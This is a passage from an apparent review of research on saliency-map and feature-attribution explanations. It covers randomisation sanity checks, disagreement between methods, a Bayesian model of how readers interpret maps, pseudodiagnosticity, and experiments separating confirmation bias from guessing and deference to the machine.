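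Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. In that case the two networks' maps should be similar, and their similarity isn't evidence against the method.

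To avoid this, they joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name one object and ignore the other. In their example, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Guided Backprop can therefore reveal something about a network when the picture includes something to ignore. It helps little with a photograph of a single centred object, where the map may look the same however the network was trained.

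*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a third objection, that the weight test gives noisy maps better scores. A method that produced random speckle would score very well, because two patches of random speckle don't resemble each other. The plain derivative maps that passed the test are quite noisy, so noise may explain some of their success.

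Binder and colleagues also ran a different test, covering highly ranked parts of a picture with blurred patches and measuring how the prediction changed. Guided Backprop did better than the plain derivative and integrated gradients, the reverse of what the weight test would suggest. They argue that faithful maps should survive some randomisation. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't use the lake, so it should stay dark in the map when only the later layers are random. That argument is convincing for a partly randomised network, but less so for the last step of the original weight test, where every layer was random and Guided Backprop's maps still hardly changed.

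None of these critics disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model it explains. They object to using the tests to rank methods, or to reject a method based on a few tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### Newer methods, transformers and text

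Researchers still use the weight test, and the systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among its measures of fidelity. Some have changed which similarity measures they use. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, leaves out a common measure of structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

Recent results vary widely between methods. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 pictures from four apple classes. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 once the output classifier was randomised. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.75 at that point and fell below 0.35 only after the randomisation reached earlier layers. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method, SplitLRP, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomising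 the last three feed-forward layers of an image network, although structural similarity fell to around 0.5.

Some saliency maps for transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together, have passed the randomization test. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that maps from a method called Grad-ECLIP change visibly as more of a transformer is randomized, though this is a judgement by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations for a transformer designed to give an explanation patch by patch.

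Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a vision transformer looked like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps from before and after randomisation. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps with no negative values. If one map gives two patches the values 5 and 6 and another gives them 6 and 5, the cosine similarity is 60/61, or 0.98, even though the maps rank the patches in opposite order.

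A saliency map also depends on the network. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared five explanation methods on eleven image networks, two of them transformers. Maps generally depended more on the learned weights if the network had first been trained on a large general collection of images, but they weren't consistently better at highlighting the regions that people had marked as relevant.

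Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions about images don't apply directly to text classifiers. This is plausible, since a sentence has no outlines for an untrained network to pick up. A result for photographs is therefore weak evidence about explanations that highlight words.

### The same map for a husky and a flute

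A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still be almost identical for every class. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the highlighting supports "flute" as much as it supports "husky".

Taking absolute values can cause this even in a simple model. Suppose the husky score is 2 × snout − 0.5 × background, and the flute score is −2 × snout + 0.5 × background. The snout counts towards a husky and against a flute, but its absolute derivative is 2 for both classes, and the background's is 0.5 for both. The two saliency maps are therefore identical, although each feature has opposite effects on the two scores.

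Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the saliency map for the correct class when they demonstrate their methods. If the maps for all classes were identical, that map would look just as reasonable even if the network were always wrong.

Samuel and colleagues tested whether people could tell such maps apart. They showed participants a photograph of an animal alongside maps for the network's four highest-scoring classes, and asked them to pick the map for the true class. Participants had studied machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

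| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 35.8% |
| Plain derivative | 31.7% |
| FullGrad | 23.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 22.2% |

Even with Grad-CAM, people chose the wrong map more often than the right one. FullGrad's maps had seemed very consistent in the bird experiment. A method that mostly outlines whatever is in the picture would produce both that consistency and FullGrad's result here, though the two experiments used different pictures and networks. The wrong choices don't prove that the maps were alike, because participants may have looked for the map that best outlined the animal when the network had relied on fur texture or the background.

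In another experiment, Samuel and colleagues used photographs that the network had misclassified. Participants saw the map for the true class beside the map for the wrongly predicted class and rated, again from 1 to 5, whether the maps justified the mistake. The averages for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38, close to "neither agree nor disagree". But the standard deviations were all above 1, so many participants must have agreed or disagreed. The figures combine answers about different photographs, so they don't show how often two people gave opposite ratings to the same pair of maps.

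### Different maps for the same prediction

People who look at explanations from different methods may reach opposite conclusions because the explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another, and would have trusted the model based on the first explanation but not the second.

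Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. The bank's original formula shows how they differ. If the applicant earned 60,000 instead of 40,000, the derivatives for income, missed payments and years at the address would still be 0.5, −2 and 0.1. Multiplying each by the applicant's value for that feature would give 3, −2 and 1. The first four measures below use only the top two features.

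| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all the features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

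Missed payments rank first by derivative, while income ranks first by product. A loan officer who doesn't know that the two methods measure different things could easily take one list as evidence that the other is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues found the same division when they compared six methods on real data. In a network trained on criminal records, plain derivatives agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and value × derivative agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the two methods in the captioned-image experiment, was 0.001 for single pixels. A viewer might see less conflict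 than that, because two maps can highlight the same object and still rank its pixels differently.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That could spare people from choosing between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the criminal-records network to 25 researchers and practitioners. When participants saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. They picked the version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and value × derivative in 7%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. People can give either kind of reason without looking at the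 explanation.

Fourteen participants had come across such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb for choosing, and five had no clear way to decide. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86%. The other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

The remaining common reason in the survey, at 32%, was that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Some participants thought the number of prior crimes should matter, for example. People who choose between explanations this way will usually pick one that fits what they already believe, regardless of what the network computed.

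## How a reader's expectations turn a saliency map into a conclusion

Someone who prefers an explanation because it matches their intuition is comparing it with the one they would have given. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) modelled this comparison mathematically for saliency maps in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. Their model predicts which class a reader will think the network chose, based on what the reader expected beforehand and how closely the map resembles the maps they would have drawn.

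### Belief projection and Bayes' rule

The model begins with belief projection, which means that people without other information assume the network decides as they would. Someone who sees a barn in a photograph expects the network to answer "barn". Yang and colleagues base this assumption on psychological research in which people predict a stranger's preferences from their own.

Call the photograph x and a possible class c. The reader's prior, P(c | x), is the probability they give to the network having chosen c before they see any explanation. Then they see the saliency map, e, and update by Bayes' rule:

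P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the reader gives to c after seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the reader would have produced this map to justify class c. The sum runs over every class c′ under consideration, including c, and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, the model compares the real map with eᴾ, the map the reader would have drawn for that class:

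p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

Here sim is the similarity of the two maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. If λ is 5, each drop of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the likelihood by about 0.61. Lambda is the only number in the model that the researchers fitted to people's answers. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of people treating two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar.

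The similarity measure is cosine similarity:

sim(e, eᴾ) = Σ eᵢeᵢᴾ ÷ (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ (eᵢᴾ)²)

The index i runs over the pixels, and eᵢ and eᵢᴾ are the two maps' values at pixel i. Suppose a photograph has only four patches, showing a barn, the weathervane on its roof, the sky and the grass. The saliency map gives them 1, 0.97, 0.32 and 0. To justify "barn", a reader would highlight only the barn, giving the map 1, 0, 0, 0. The products add up to 1, the first square root is 1.43 and the second is 1, so the similarity is 0.70. To justify "flagpole", the reader would highlight only the weathervane, and the similarity would be 0.97 ÷ 1.43, or 0.68.

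With two classes, the formula simplifies to multiplying the odds of the first class (its probability divided by the other's) by exp[λ × (first similarity − second similarity)]. Only the difference between the similarities matters, so a map that closely resembles both drawings is as uninformative as one that resembles neither.

### The test with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the model on 89 photographs that an image network called ResNet-50 had classified, 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants saw two labels and said which one they thought the network had chosen. One was the true label. The other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a class it tended to confuse with the true one.

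A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, while 46 others also saw saliency maps. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged them, giving more weight to masks that left the network more confident in its answer.

Two other groups supplied the drawings. One group drew around the object named by the true label, and the other drew around the regions they believed the network had attended to when it predicted the alternative label. The researchers averaged the drawings for each photograph and label to get eᴾ. For the prior, they used the share of the control group that chose each label.

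The control group chose the true label 73% of the time, although the network classified only 34% of the photographs correctly. The percentages below, derived from the paper's regression results, show how often people correctly predicted the network's answer.

| | Without maps | With maps | Model's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network was right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Network was wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% | 45% |

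The maps helped people predict the network's errors, but on the photographs it got wrong, their predictions were still slightly less accurate than a coin toss. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people's predictions were less accurate with the map than without it.

Across the photographs, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers was 0.86. The prior probably accounts for much of this correlation, because photographs that were easy without a map would mostly remain easy with one, so comparing the full model with weaker variants is more informative. For each photograph, Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the other 88 and measured the squared error of the prediction for the one left out.

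| Variant | What it changes | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the map | 0.014 |
| L1 distance | Adds up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel, instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 |
| Beta distribution | Treats similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 as equally strong evidence | 0.015 |

The prior-only variant predicts that maps change nothing, so its error is the average squared difference between the two groups' answers. With maps, people predicted the network correctly 8 percentage points more often on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between photographs, which gives an error of about 0.035. The full model therefore removes roughly 40% of this error. Some of the remaining error must be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 50 people. The L1 variant achieves most of the same improvement, so comparing the map with people's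 drawings seems to matter more than the exact formula used.

The test provides less evidence about differences between readers. Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew the true objects, and 8 of the 80 in the other group, because their drawings were too far from the average. They wanted to remove careless participants, but the rule would also exclude a careful person who expected the network to use an unusual part of the image. The people who supplied the priors also never saw the maps, so the experiment can't show whether someone with a strong expectation reads a map differently from someone with a weak one.

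Averaging can also mislead. Suppose half the readers start at 0.85 for "barn" and half at 0.15, and a map multiplies everyone's odds by 7.4. Their posteriors are about 0.98 and 0.57, which average 0.77, whereas applying the same update to the average prior of 0.5 gives 0.88. A model can therefore describe a group fairly well and still be wrong about its individual members.

### Maps and the network's mistakes

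The pattern in the first table had already appeared in a larger experiment, reported in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). Bayesian teaching chooses explanations by how strongly they should lead a simulated reader to the network's actual answer. The experiment tested 15 combinations of labels, example images and saliency maps with 631 participants, who each made about 150 predictions.

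Without explanations, 76 people predicted the network's answer 85% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. With maps and helpful examples, another 66 people scored 79% and 44%. Across all conditions, maps made people better at predicting the network's errors and worse at predicting its correct answers. Helpful examples, unlike randomly chosen ones, improved predictions mainly when the network was right.

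Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how often the network is wrong. The experiment used two errors for every correct answer, and the overall score rose from 50% to 55%. The explanations raised the score by about 11 points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 6 when it was right, so they would have lowered the overall score if the network had been wrong less than about 36% of the time. In the 2022 experiment, that threshold is about 18%.

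Much of the improvement in predicting the network's errors came from people expecting more mistakes overall. Without explanations, people expected the true label for 85% of the photographs the network got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a gap of 18 points. With explanations, the figures were 79% and 56%, a gap of 23 points, so people had become only slightly better at telling the two kinds of photograph apart. In the 2022 experiment, the gap grew from 19 to 30 points, which is stronger evidence that people used what the maps showed.

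Yang and colleagues also asked seven raters how familiar they were with each pair of categories. When people could easily tell two categories apart, they were more likely to assume that the network would be right too. Familiarity therefore improved their predictions when the network was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the maps weakened both effects. The researchers take this as evidence of belief projection, but the equations also work if the prior comes from a belief that image classifiers are usually accurate. Someone with that belief would behave the same way, because they too would use their own answer as the best guess at the true one.

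In both experiments, saliency maps on average moved people's predictions away from the true label. This counts against the strongest version of the confirmation bias claim, that people read every map as support for what they already expected. If they did, the maps would have left their predictions unchanged or moved them further towards the true label.

### Two readers of an ambiguous map

The barn photograph can illustrate, with invented numbers, what the model predicts when readers begin with opposite expectations. Ana sees a barn and gives a probability of 0.85 that the network chose "barn". Ben has seen the network mistake weathervanes for flagpoles, so he gives "barn" only 0.15. Both would draw the same maps for the two classes. The real map has a similarity of 0.70 to the barn drawing and 0.68 to the flagpole drawing, and lambda is 5.

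The map multiplies the odds of "barn" by exp(5 × 0.02), or 1.105. Ana's odds rise from 5.67 to 6.26, a probability of 0.862, and Ben's rise from 0.176 to 0.195, a probability of 0.163. They still disagree strongly, and each could truthfully say the map fits their conclusion. But the map has made Ana only slightly surer of "barn" and Ben slightly less sure of "flagpole".

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If two people would draw the same maps and both follow Bayes' rule, any saliency map multiplies their odds by the same factor. Ana's odds are 32 times Ben's both before and after they see the map. They may still disagree after seeing an ambiguous map, but no map can make both of them more confident in opposite answers.

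That requires a further error, such as each of them checking the map only against their own hypothesis. Suppose they compare the map's similarity to that hypothesis with a baseline of 0.30, roughly what they would expect from an unrelated map, rather than with its similarity to the rival hypothesis. Ana's calculation is then exp(5 × (0.70 − 0.30)), or 7.39, which raises her odds of "barn" to 41.9. Ben's is exp(5 × (0.68 − 0.30)), or 6.69, which raises his odds of "flagpole" to 37.9.

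| | Ana's probability for "barn" | Ben's probability for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the map | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| After comparing it with both drawings | 0.862 | 0.837 |
| After comparing it with their own hypothesis and the baseline | 0.977 | 0.974 |

The same map has now made Ana and Ben nearly certain of contradictory conclusions, as the 2019 sentence about feature-based explanations describes. How certain they become depends on the invented numbers. With a baseline of 0.50, Ana would end at 0.94 and Ben at 0.93. With the original baseline and a λ of 1, both would end at about 0.89.

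Like Klayman and Ha's positive tests, a one-sided check can also count against the hypothesis. If the map's similarity to the barn drawing were only 0.10, Ana's probability would fall from 0.85 to 0.68. One-sided checking does the most harm when a map fits several hypotheses fairly well, as many maps do.

Ana and Ben can also both grow confident without neglecting the rival answer, if they draw different maps. Ana might expect a network that predicts "barn" to highlight the whole roofline, including the weathervane, while Ben expects it to highlight only the doors. If the real map's similarities to Ana's drawings are 0.80 for "barn" and 0.50 for "flagpole", and Ben's are the reverse, both end at 0.96 for their preferred answer. Each has followed Bayes' rule, but they disagree about what the map means. Yang and colleagues' averaged drawings can't show how often this happens.

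### Pseudodiagnosticity

In 1979, Michael Doherty and three colleagues coined the term pseudodiagnosticity for people's tendency to choose information about one hypothesis when they need to compare two. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) describes the 1979 experiment and reports a new one with 167 students.

The students had to imagine finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle on the seabed, knowing that it came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Each island had about the same number of registered pots, so neither was more likely at the start. Stickers covered four percentages, and the students could uncover two before choosing an island.

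| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Pots with a wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Pots with a curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Anyone who uncovered a whole row learned that the feature was more common on Shell Island. Anyone who uncovered both Coral figures learned that most Coral pots looked like theirs. Taking this as support for Coral is a mistake, because both features are more common on Shell. Ana makes the same mistake when she notices that the map looks a lot like her barn drawing and checks nothing else.

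Of the 87 students in the control group, only 20% uncovered a row on the first of four problems, and 33% on the last. The original researchers point out that every student who chose worthless data still drew a conclusion about the island. But the students had to name one of the islands, so this is weak evidence that they felt confident.

Another 80 students had to uncover a third sticker after learning the right answer, so they always saw one complete row. The share who chose a row rose from 26% on the first problem to 71% on the last, and the change was largest among students who had just been wrong. In the control group, by contrast, all 41 students who had chosen uninformative data on the third problem but still named the right island chose uninformative data again on the fourth. A person who checks saliency maps against one hypothesis could likewise be right often enough to see no reason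 to stop, particularly if the network usually gives the answer they expect.

According to *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, people whose hypothesis fits the evidence well disregard how probable the evidence would be under the rival hypothesis if their own was probable to begin with. If their hypothesis was improbable, they use that information to resolve the conflict between its low initial probability and its good fit. Ana and Ben are both in the first situation, since each starts with a probability of 0.85 for their own hypothesis and sees a reasonable match.

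The task may also matter. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) notes earlier findings that people compare hypotheses more readily when choosing between courses of action than when only working out which hypothesis is true. The way an explanation is presented could have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues' participants saw both labels beside every map, and the workers in the captioned-image experiment had to rate both the image and the caption, so they had a reason to consider both. A user who sees one prediction with one map has no similar prompt to consider an alternative.

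### Whether the neglect is irrational

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that the experiments show a bias. In the version they analyse, participants know one percentage and can ask for one more. The usual view is that only the matching percentage for the rival hypothesis is useful, because participants need it to calculate a likelihood ratio. Crupi and colleagues reply that someone who wants to pick the true hypothesis should ask for the percentage that most improves their chance of being right, and that this is often a second percentage for the same hypothesis.

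A simplified calculation shows how this can be true. Suppose the islands are equally likely, 65% of Coral pots have a wide mouth, and each of the other three percentages is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Someone who picks the likelier island without learning more will be right 57% of the time. Learning how many Shell pots have a wide mouth raises this to 62%, but learning how many Coral pots have a curved handle instead raises it to 65%. The unknown Shell percentages average 50%, so the Coral percentages are informative even without them.

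If only 35% of Coral pots have a wide mouth, the order reverses, and the question about Shell's wide mouths gives 66% against 62%. Crupi and colleagues cite an experiment by Mynatt and others in which people behaved this way, with most asking for the rival's figure when the first figure was 35%. Crupi and Girotto (2014) say in *From is to ought, and back* that some of the original researchers later criticised the 2009 analysis with a new argument and did not try to revive the old one.

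Ana and Ben can reasonably use a baseline of 0.30 for the rival if they have no idea what the rival's map would look like. But Ana can see the weathervane in the photograph, so she only has to ask herself what she would have highlighted for "flagpole" to find that the similarity is 0.68. Her mistake is to use the generic baseline instead of this better estimate.

Bayes' rule requires readers to stay close to their prior after seeing an ambiguous map. When Ana moves from 0.85 to 0.862, she is responding correctly to evidence that hardly distinguishes the two classes, and so is Ben. Someone who sees only their final answers might accuse both of confirmation bias, although neither interpreted the map in a biased way.

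The prior can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues' control group expected the network to be right far more often than it was, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs that it misclassified. The same expectation might have been quite accurate for ordinary photographs. Readers with a mistaken prior need information about the network's record, such as how often it confuses weathervanes with flagpoles. If they are instead reading the map in a biased way, they need a better comparison of the hypotheses.

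Bayes' rule also shows where bias would enter. The prior should count once, and it shouldn't affect the judgement of how well the map fits each class. If Ana's expectation makes the map look more barn-like to her, raising that similarity to 0.80 and lowering the other to 0.58, her final probability is 0.94 instead of 0.86, because she has counted her expectation twice, once as the prior and once as evidence. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people with different expectations to rate how well the same map fits each hypothesis, which Yang and colleagues didn't do in either experiment.

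### The strategies people use with tables

The Bayesian model describes how people's answers change, but people may reason very differently from the way its equations suggest. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) began by listening to twenty university students think aloud as they predicted the outputs of models that classified wines, forests or people's incomes from five columns of data. Some students saw no explanation, some saw a score for how important each column was, and others saw signed scores that also showed which label each column favoured. After each practice case, the students learned the model's answer.

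With signed scores, all of the students settled on the same method of adding up the evidence for each label. Importance scores alone led to several strategies:

- Some students looked at the most important columns and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some gave each column a direction based on earlier cases, then added up the scores.
- Some looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the data, for example by choosing one label whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol.
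- Some became confused and went back to a few columns that had seemed useful before, ignoring the explanation.

The students who added directions were filling in which label each feature supported, because the explanation had left that out. Suppose the scores for a wine are 5 for alcohol and 3 for sulphates. One reader remembers high alcohol going with the first label and high sulphates with the second, so they choose the first. Another remembers the reverse and chooses the second. Both do the same sum with the same scores, but their memories of earlier cases lead them to opposite answers.

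CoAX turns these strategies into a computer model of memory. In its basic form, the simulated reader recalls earlier cases and predicts the label of the most similar ones. As in Yang and colleagues' model, a case's influence falls exponentially as its similarity decreases. Influence also fades with time, so a case seen four steps ago has half the influence of an equally similar one seen one step ago. The other strategies change which columns the reader compares or add a sum of scores.

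Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online and found the strategy that best matched each person's answers in each session. When people had importance scores, adding up directed scores best matched 37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset. Ignoring the explanation best matched 22–35%, recalling cases with similar values in the important columns 18–37%, and using the importance scores alone 3–7%. About 14% of participants gave answers that looked most like random guessing, and the researchers left them out of these comparisons.

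People differ considerably in how they use the same kind of explanation, though the evidence for individual strategies is indirect. The researchers inferred each person's strategy from 18 answers, which several strategies could often have produced. CoAX assigned a higher probability to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did. But when people had signed scores, a small neural network did better on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The 0.988 correlation between simulated and real accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set up the simulated readers using the same people's answers.

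CoAX and the Bayesian model cover expectations from different sources. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics participants would know little about and hid the real names of the labels to limit the influence of prior knowledge, so participants had to use the practice cases to learn what to expect. Yang and colleagues used everyday objects and gave no feedback, so their participants had to rely on what they already believed. A loan officer who has worked with a model for a year brings both kinds of expectation to its explanations, and neither experiment shows which would have more influence when they conflict.

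## Telling confirmation bias from guessing and from deference to the machine

Suppose a loan officer expects an applicant to repay, sees a prediction of repayment with a feature-based explanation, and approves the loan. She may have read the explanation as support for what she already expected. She may also have copied the prediction, or failed to understand the explanation and guessed. Her approval looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary people's expectations or the machine's output and see which one the answers follow.

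### What each account predicts

People who guess give answers unrelated to their expectations or to the machine's prediction. Automation bias means deferring to a machine's output because a machine produced it, so people's answers follow the prediction whatever they believed before. With confirmation bias, people's answers follow what they already believed.

| Comparison | Guessing | Automation bias | Confirmation bias |
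|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with opposite expectations see the same prediction and explanation | Both groups give the same random mix of answers | Both groups give the machine's answer | The groups disagree, and by more than they would without the explanation |
| Readers with the same expectation see opposite predictions | Both groups give the same random mix of answers | The groups give opposite answers | Both groups mostly give the answer they expected |

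Like the Hannah experiment, the first comparison needs some people who don't see the evidence, because groups that ignore an explanation will disagree too.

Showing people opposite predictions is a good test for deference, but opposite predictions normally come with different explanations, so someone who changes their answer may be responding to either. To tell which, researchers need another group that sees the predictions without explanations.

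People can defer to a machine only when its prediction answers the question they face. The workers in the captioned-image experiment had to say whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and a prediction of "cab" doesn't answer that. They could follow the highlighting but not copy an answer, so automation bias is a poor explanation of the 2018 result. That leaves guessing, misleading highlighting and confirmation bias, and Kim and colleagues had no record of what the workers believed beforehand. Deference becomes a serious alternative to confirmation bias when a doctor or loan officer sees a prediction about the thing they must decide.

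### A model that answers unlike a person

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) separated people's expectations from the right answer by changing the model. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether one already believes it instead of by its logic. In the standard experiments, people more often reject a valid argument when its premises or conclusion are hard to believe. González and colleagues suspected that belief bias was distorting tests of explanations. If a model usually answers as a person would, people can predict its answers without looking at the explanation.

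Their participants read a question and a short Wikipedia passage, then marked the words they thought the model had given as its answer. After each question, they saw the model's actual answer. One model was an ordinary question-answering network that got about 75% of the questions right. The researchers had trained another to find the last word of the question and give its first occurrence in the passage, and it was right about 15% of the time. Some participants saw the ten most important words highlighted, as measured by either the plain derivative or integrated gradients, and others saw no highlighting. Each of the 123 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave 35 answers, and the researchers discarded each person's first 15 as practice.

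| Share of people's answers that matched | No highlighting | Integrated gradients | Plain derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model's answer | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| The correct answer, with the ordinary model | 46% | 88% | 81% |
| The last-word model's answer | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| The correct answer, with the last-word model | 48% | 22% | 6% |

The results for the ordinary model can't show whether people followed their expectations or the highlighting, because both usually pointed to the same words. With the last-word model, they pointed to different words. Without highlighting, people gave the correct answer three times as often as the model's answer, even after fifteen rounds of seeing what the model did. This belief projection is fairly direct evidence that expectations guide people when they have no highlighting to use.

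Highlighting then moved most people away from what they expected. The share who gave the correct answer fell from 48% to 22% with integrated gradients and 6% with the plain derivative. Yang and colleagues' maps also moved people away from their priors on average, but by much less. But the task here was easier, because the highlighting often covered the model's answer and a reader could just mark a highlighted word, which is hardly possible with an ambiguous map of a cab.

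Guessing also accounts for some of the data. Without highlighting, at least 36% of the answers about the last-word model matched neither the model's answer nor the correct one. González and colleagues suggest that people may have used their prior beliefs for some questions and chosen at random for others.

The researchers also added distracting sentences to the passages, which tend to fool models but not people. For the ordinary model with plain derivatives, 60% of people's answers matched the correct answer and 49% matched the model's. González and colleagues take this as a sign that people were relying on their beliefs. But the gap was almost the same without highlighting, at 48% and 38%, so the highlighting did not make people favor the correct answer more strongly. With integrated gradients the gap reversed, with 35% matching the correct answer and 52% matching the model's. The model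 and the passages were the same in each case, so beliefs alone can't explain the reversal.

In another experiment, 48 people saw highlighting from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. Choosing between the ordinary model and the last-word model, they were right 89% of the time with plain derivatives and 95% with integrated gradients. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a smaller network, which scored about 20 points below the ordinary one on a standard measure of accuracy but made more human-like choices. People were still right 85% of the time with plain derivatives, but only 52% with integrated gradients.

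González and colleagues' explanation is that people had been picking the model whose highlighting matched their own beliefs, and couldn't do this once both models' highlighting roughly matched. This fits the fall to 52% but not the 85%, since people were choosing between the same two models in both cases. People's comments suggest a simpler explanation, that some were guessing because they found nothing useful in the highlighting. About half of those on the smaller network with integrated gradients complained that irrelevant words were highlighted, compared with about 15% with plain derivatives.

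In both experiments, the researchers used the correct answer as a stand-in for what participants expected, instead of asking them. This is reasonable for factual questions, where most readers will agree, but it can't show how two people with different expectations would read the same highlighting.

### Liking a map because it looks right

The term "explanation confirmation bias" comes from *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), where it means judging an explanation by how well it matches the one the reader had in mind. This differs somewhat from the bias of reading the same explanation as support for opposite conclusions. A reader who praises an explanation for highlighting the words she would have highlighted has judged the explanation, but she may not go on to draw a conclusion from it.

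Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and either highlight the words that justified their answers or explain them in writing. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. The highlighting came from integrated gradients, a related method called conservative LRP, or the people in the first group. A control version highlighted only the answer. The researchers told all 136 that a machine had produced everything they saw.

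People rated human highlighting as better than integrated gradients when the answer was correct, but the ratings did not differ reliably when it was wrong. Pafla and colleagues infer that people agreed about which words a good explanation should highlight, and rated integrated gradients lower for missing them.

But highlighting just the answer also earned better ratings than integrated gradients for correct answers, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those for human highlighting. Perhaps people like a short, tidy pointer to the relevant place. The machine maps were more scattered and scored much lower for helpfulness. The researchers could not separate a preference for tidiness from a match with expectations without knowing what each of the 136 raters would have highlighted. The human highlighting came from other people, so it shows what readers tend to choose, not what any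 one rater expected.

The rest of the evidence is informal. Pafla and colleagues describe their own reactions while preparing the study, when they were pleased with a map that highlighted the words they would have chosen and frustrated with one that did not. They also cite work by Morrison and others, in which participants' comments suggested that explanations reassured people who already agreed with them, whether or not those people were right. These reports justify an experiment, but they can't establish how common the bias is or how much it changes decisions. Pafla and colleagues leave that experiment to later research and recommend pairing good and bad explanations with both right and wrong predictions. This design would show whether a convincing explanation leads people to accept a wrong prediction. To show whether the explanation convinces readers because they expected it, researchers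 would also need to record what readers expected.

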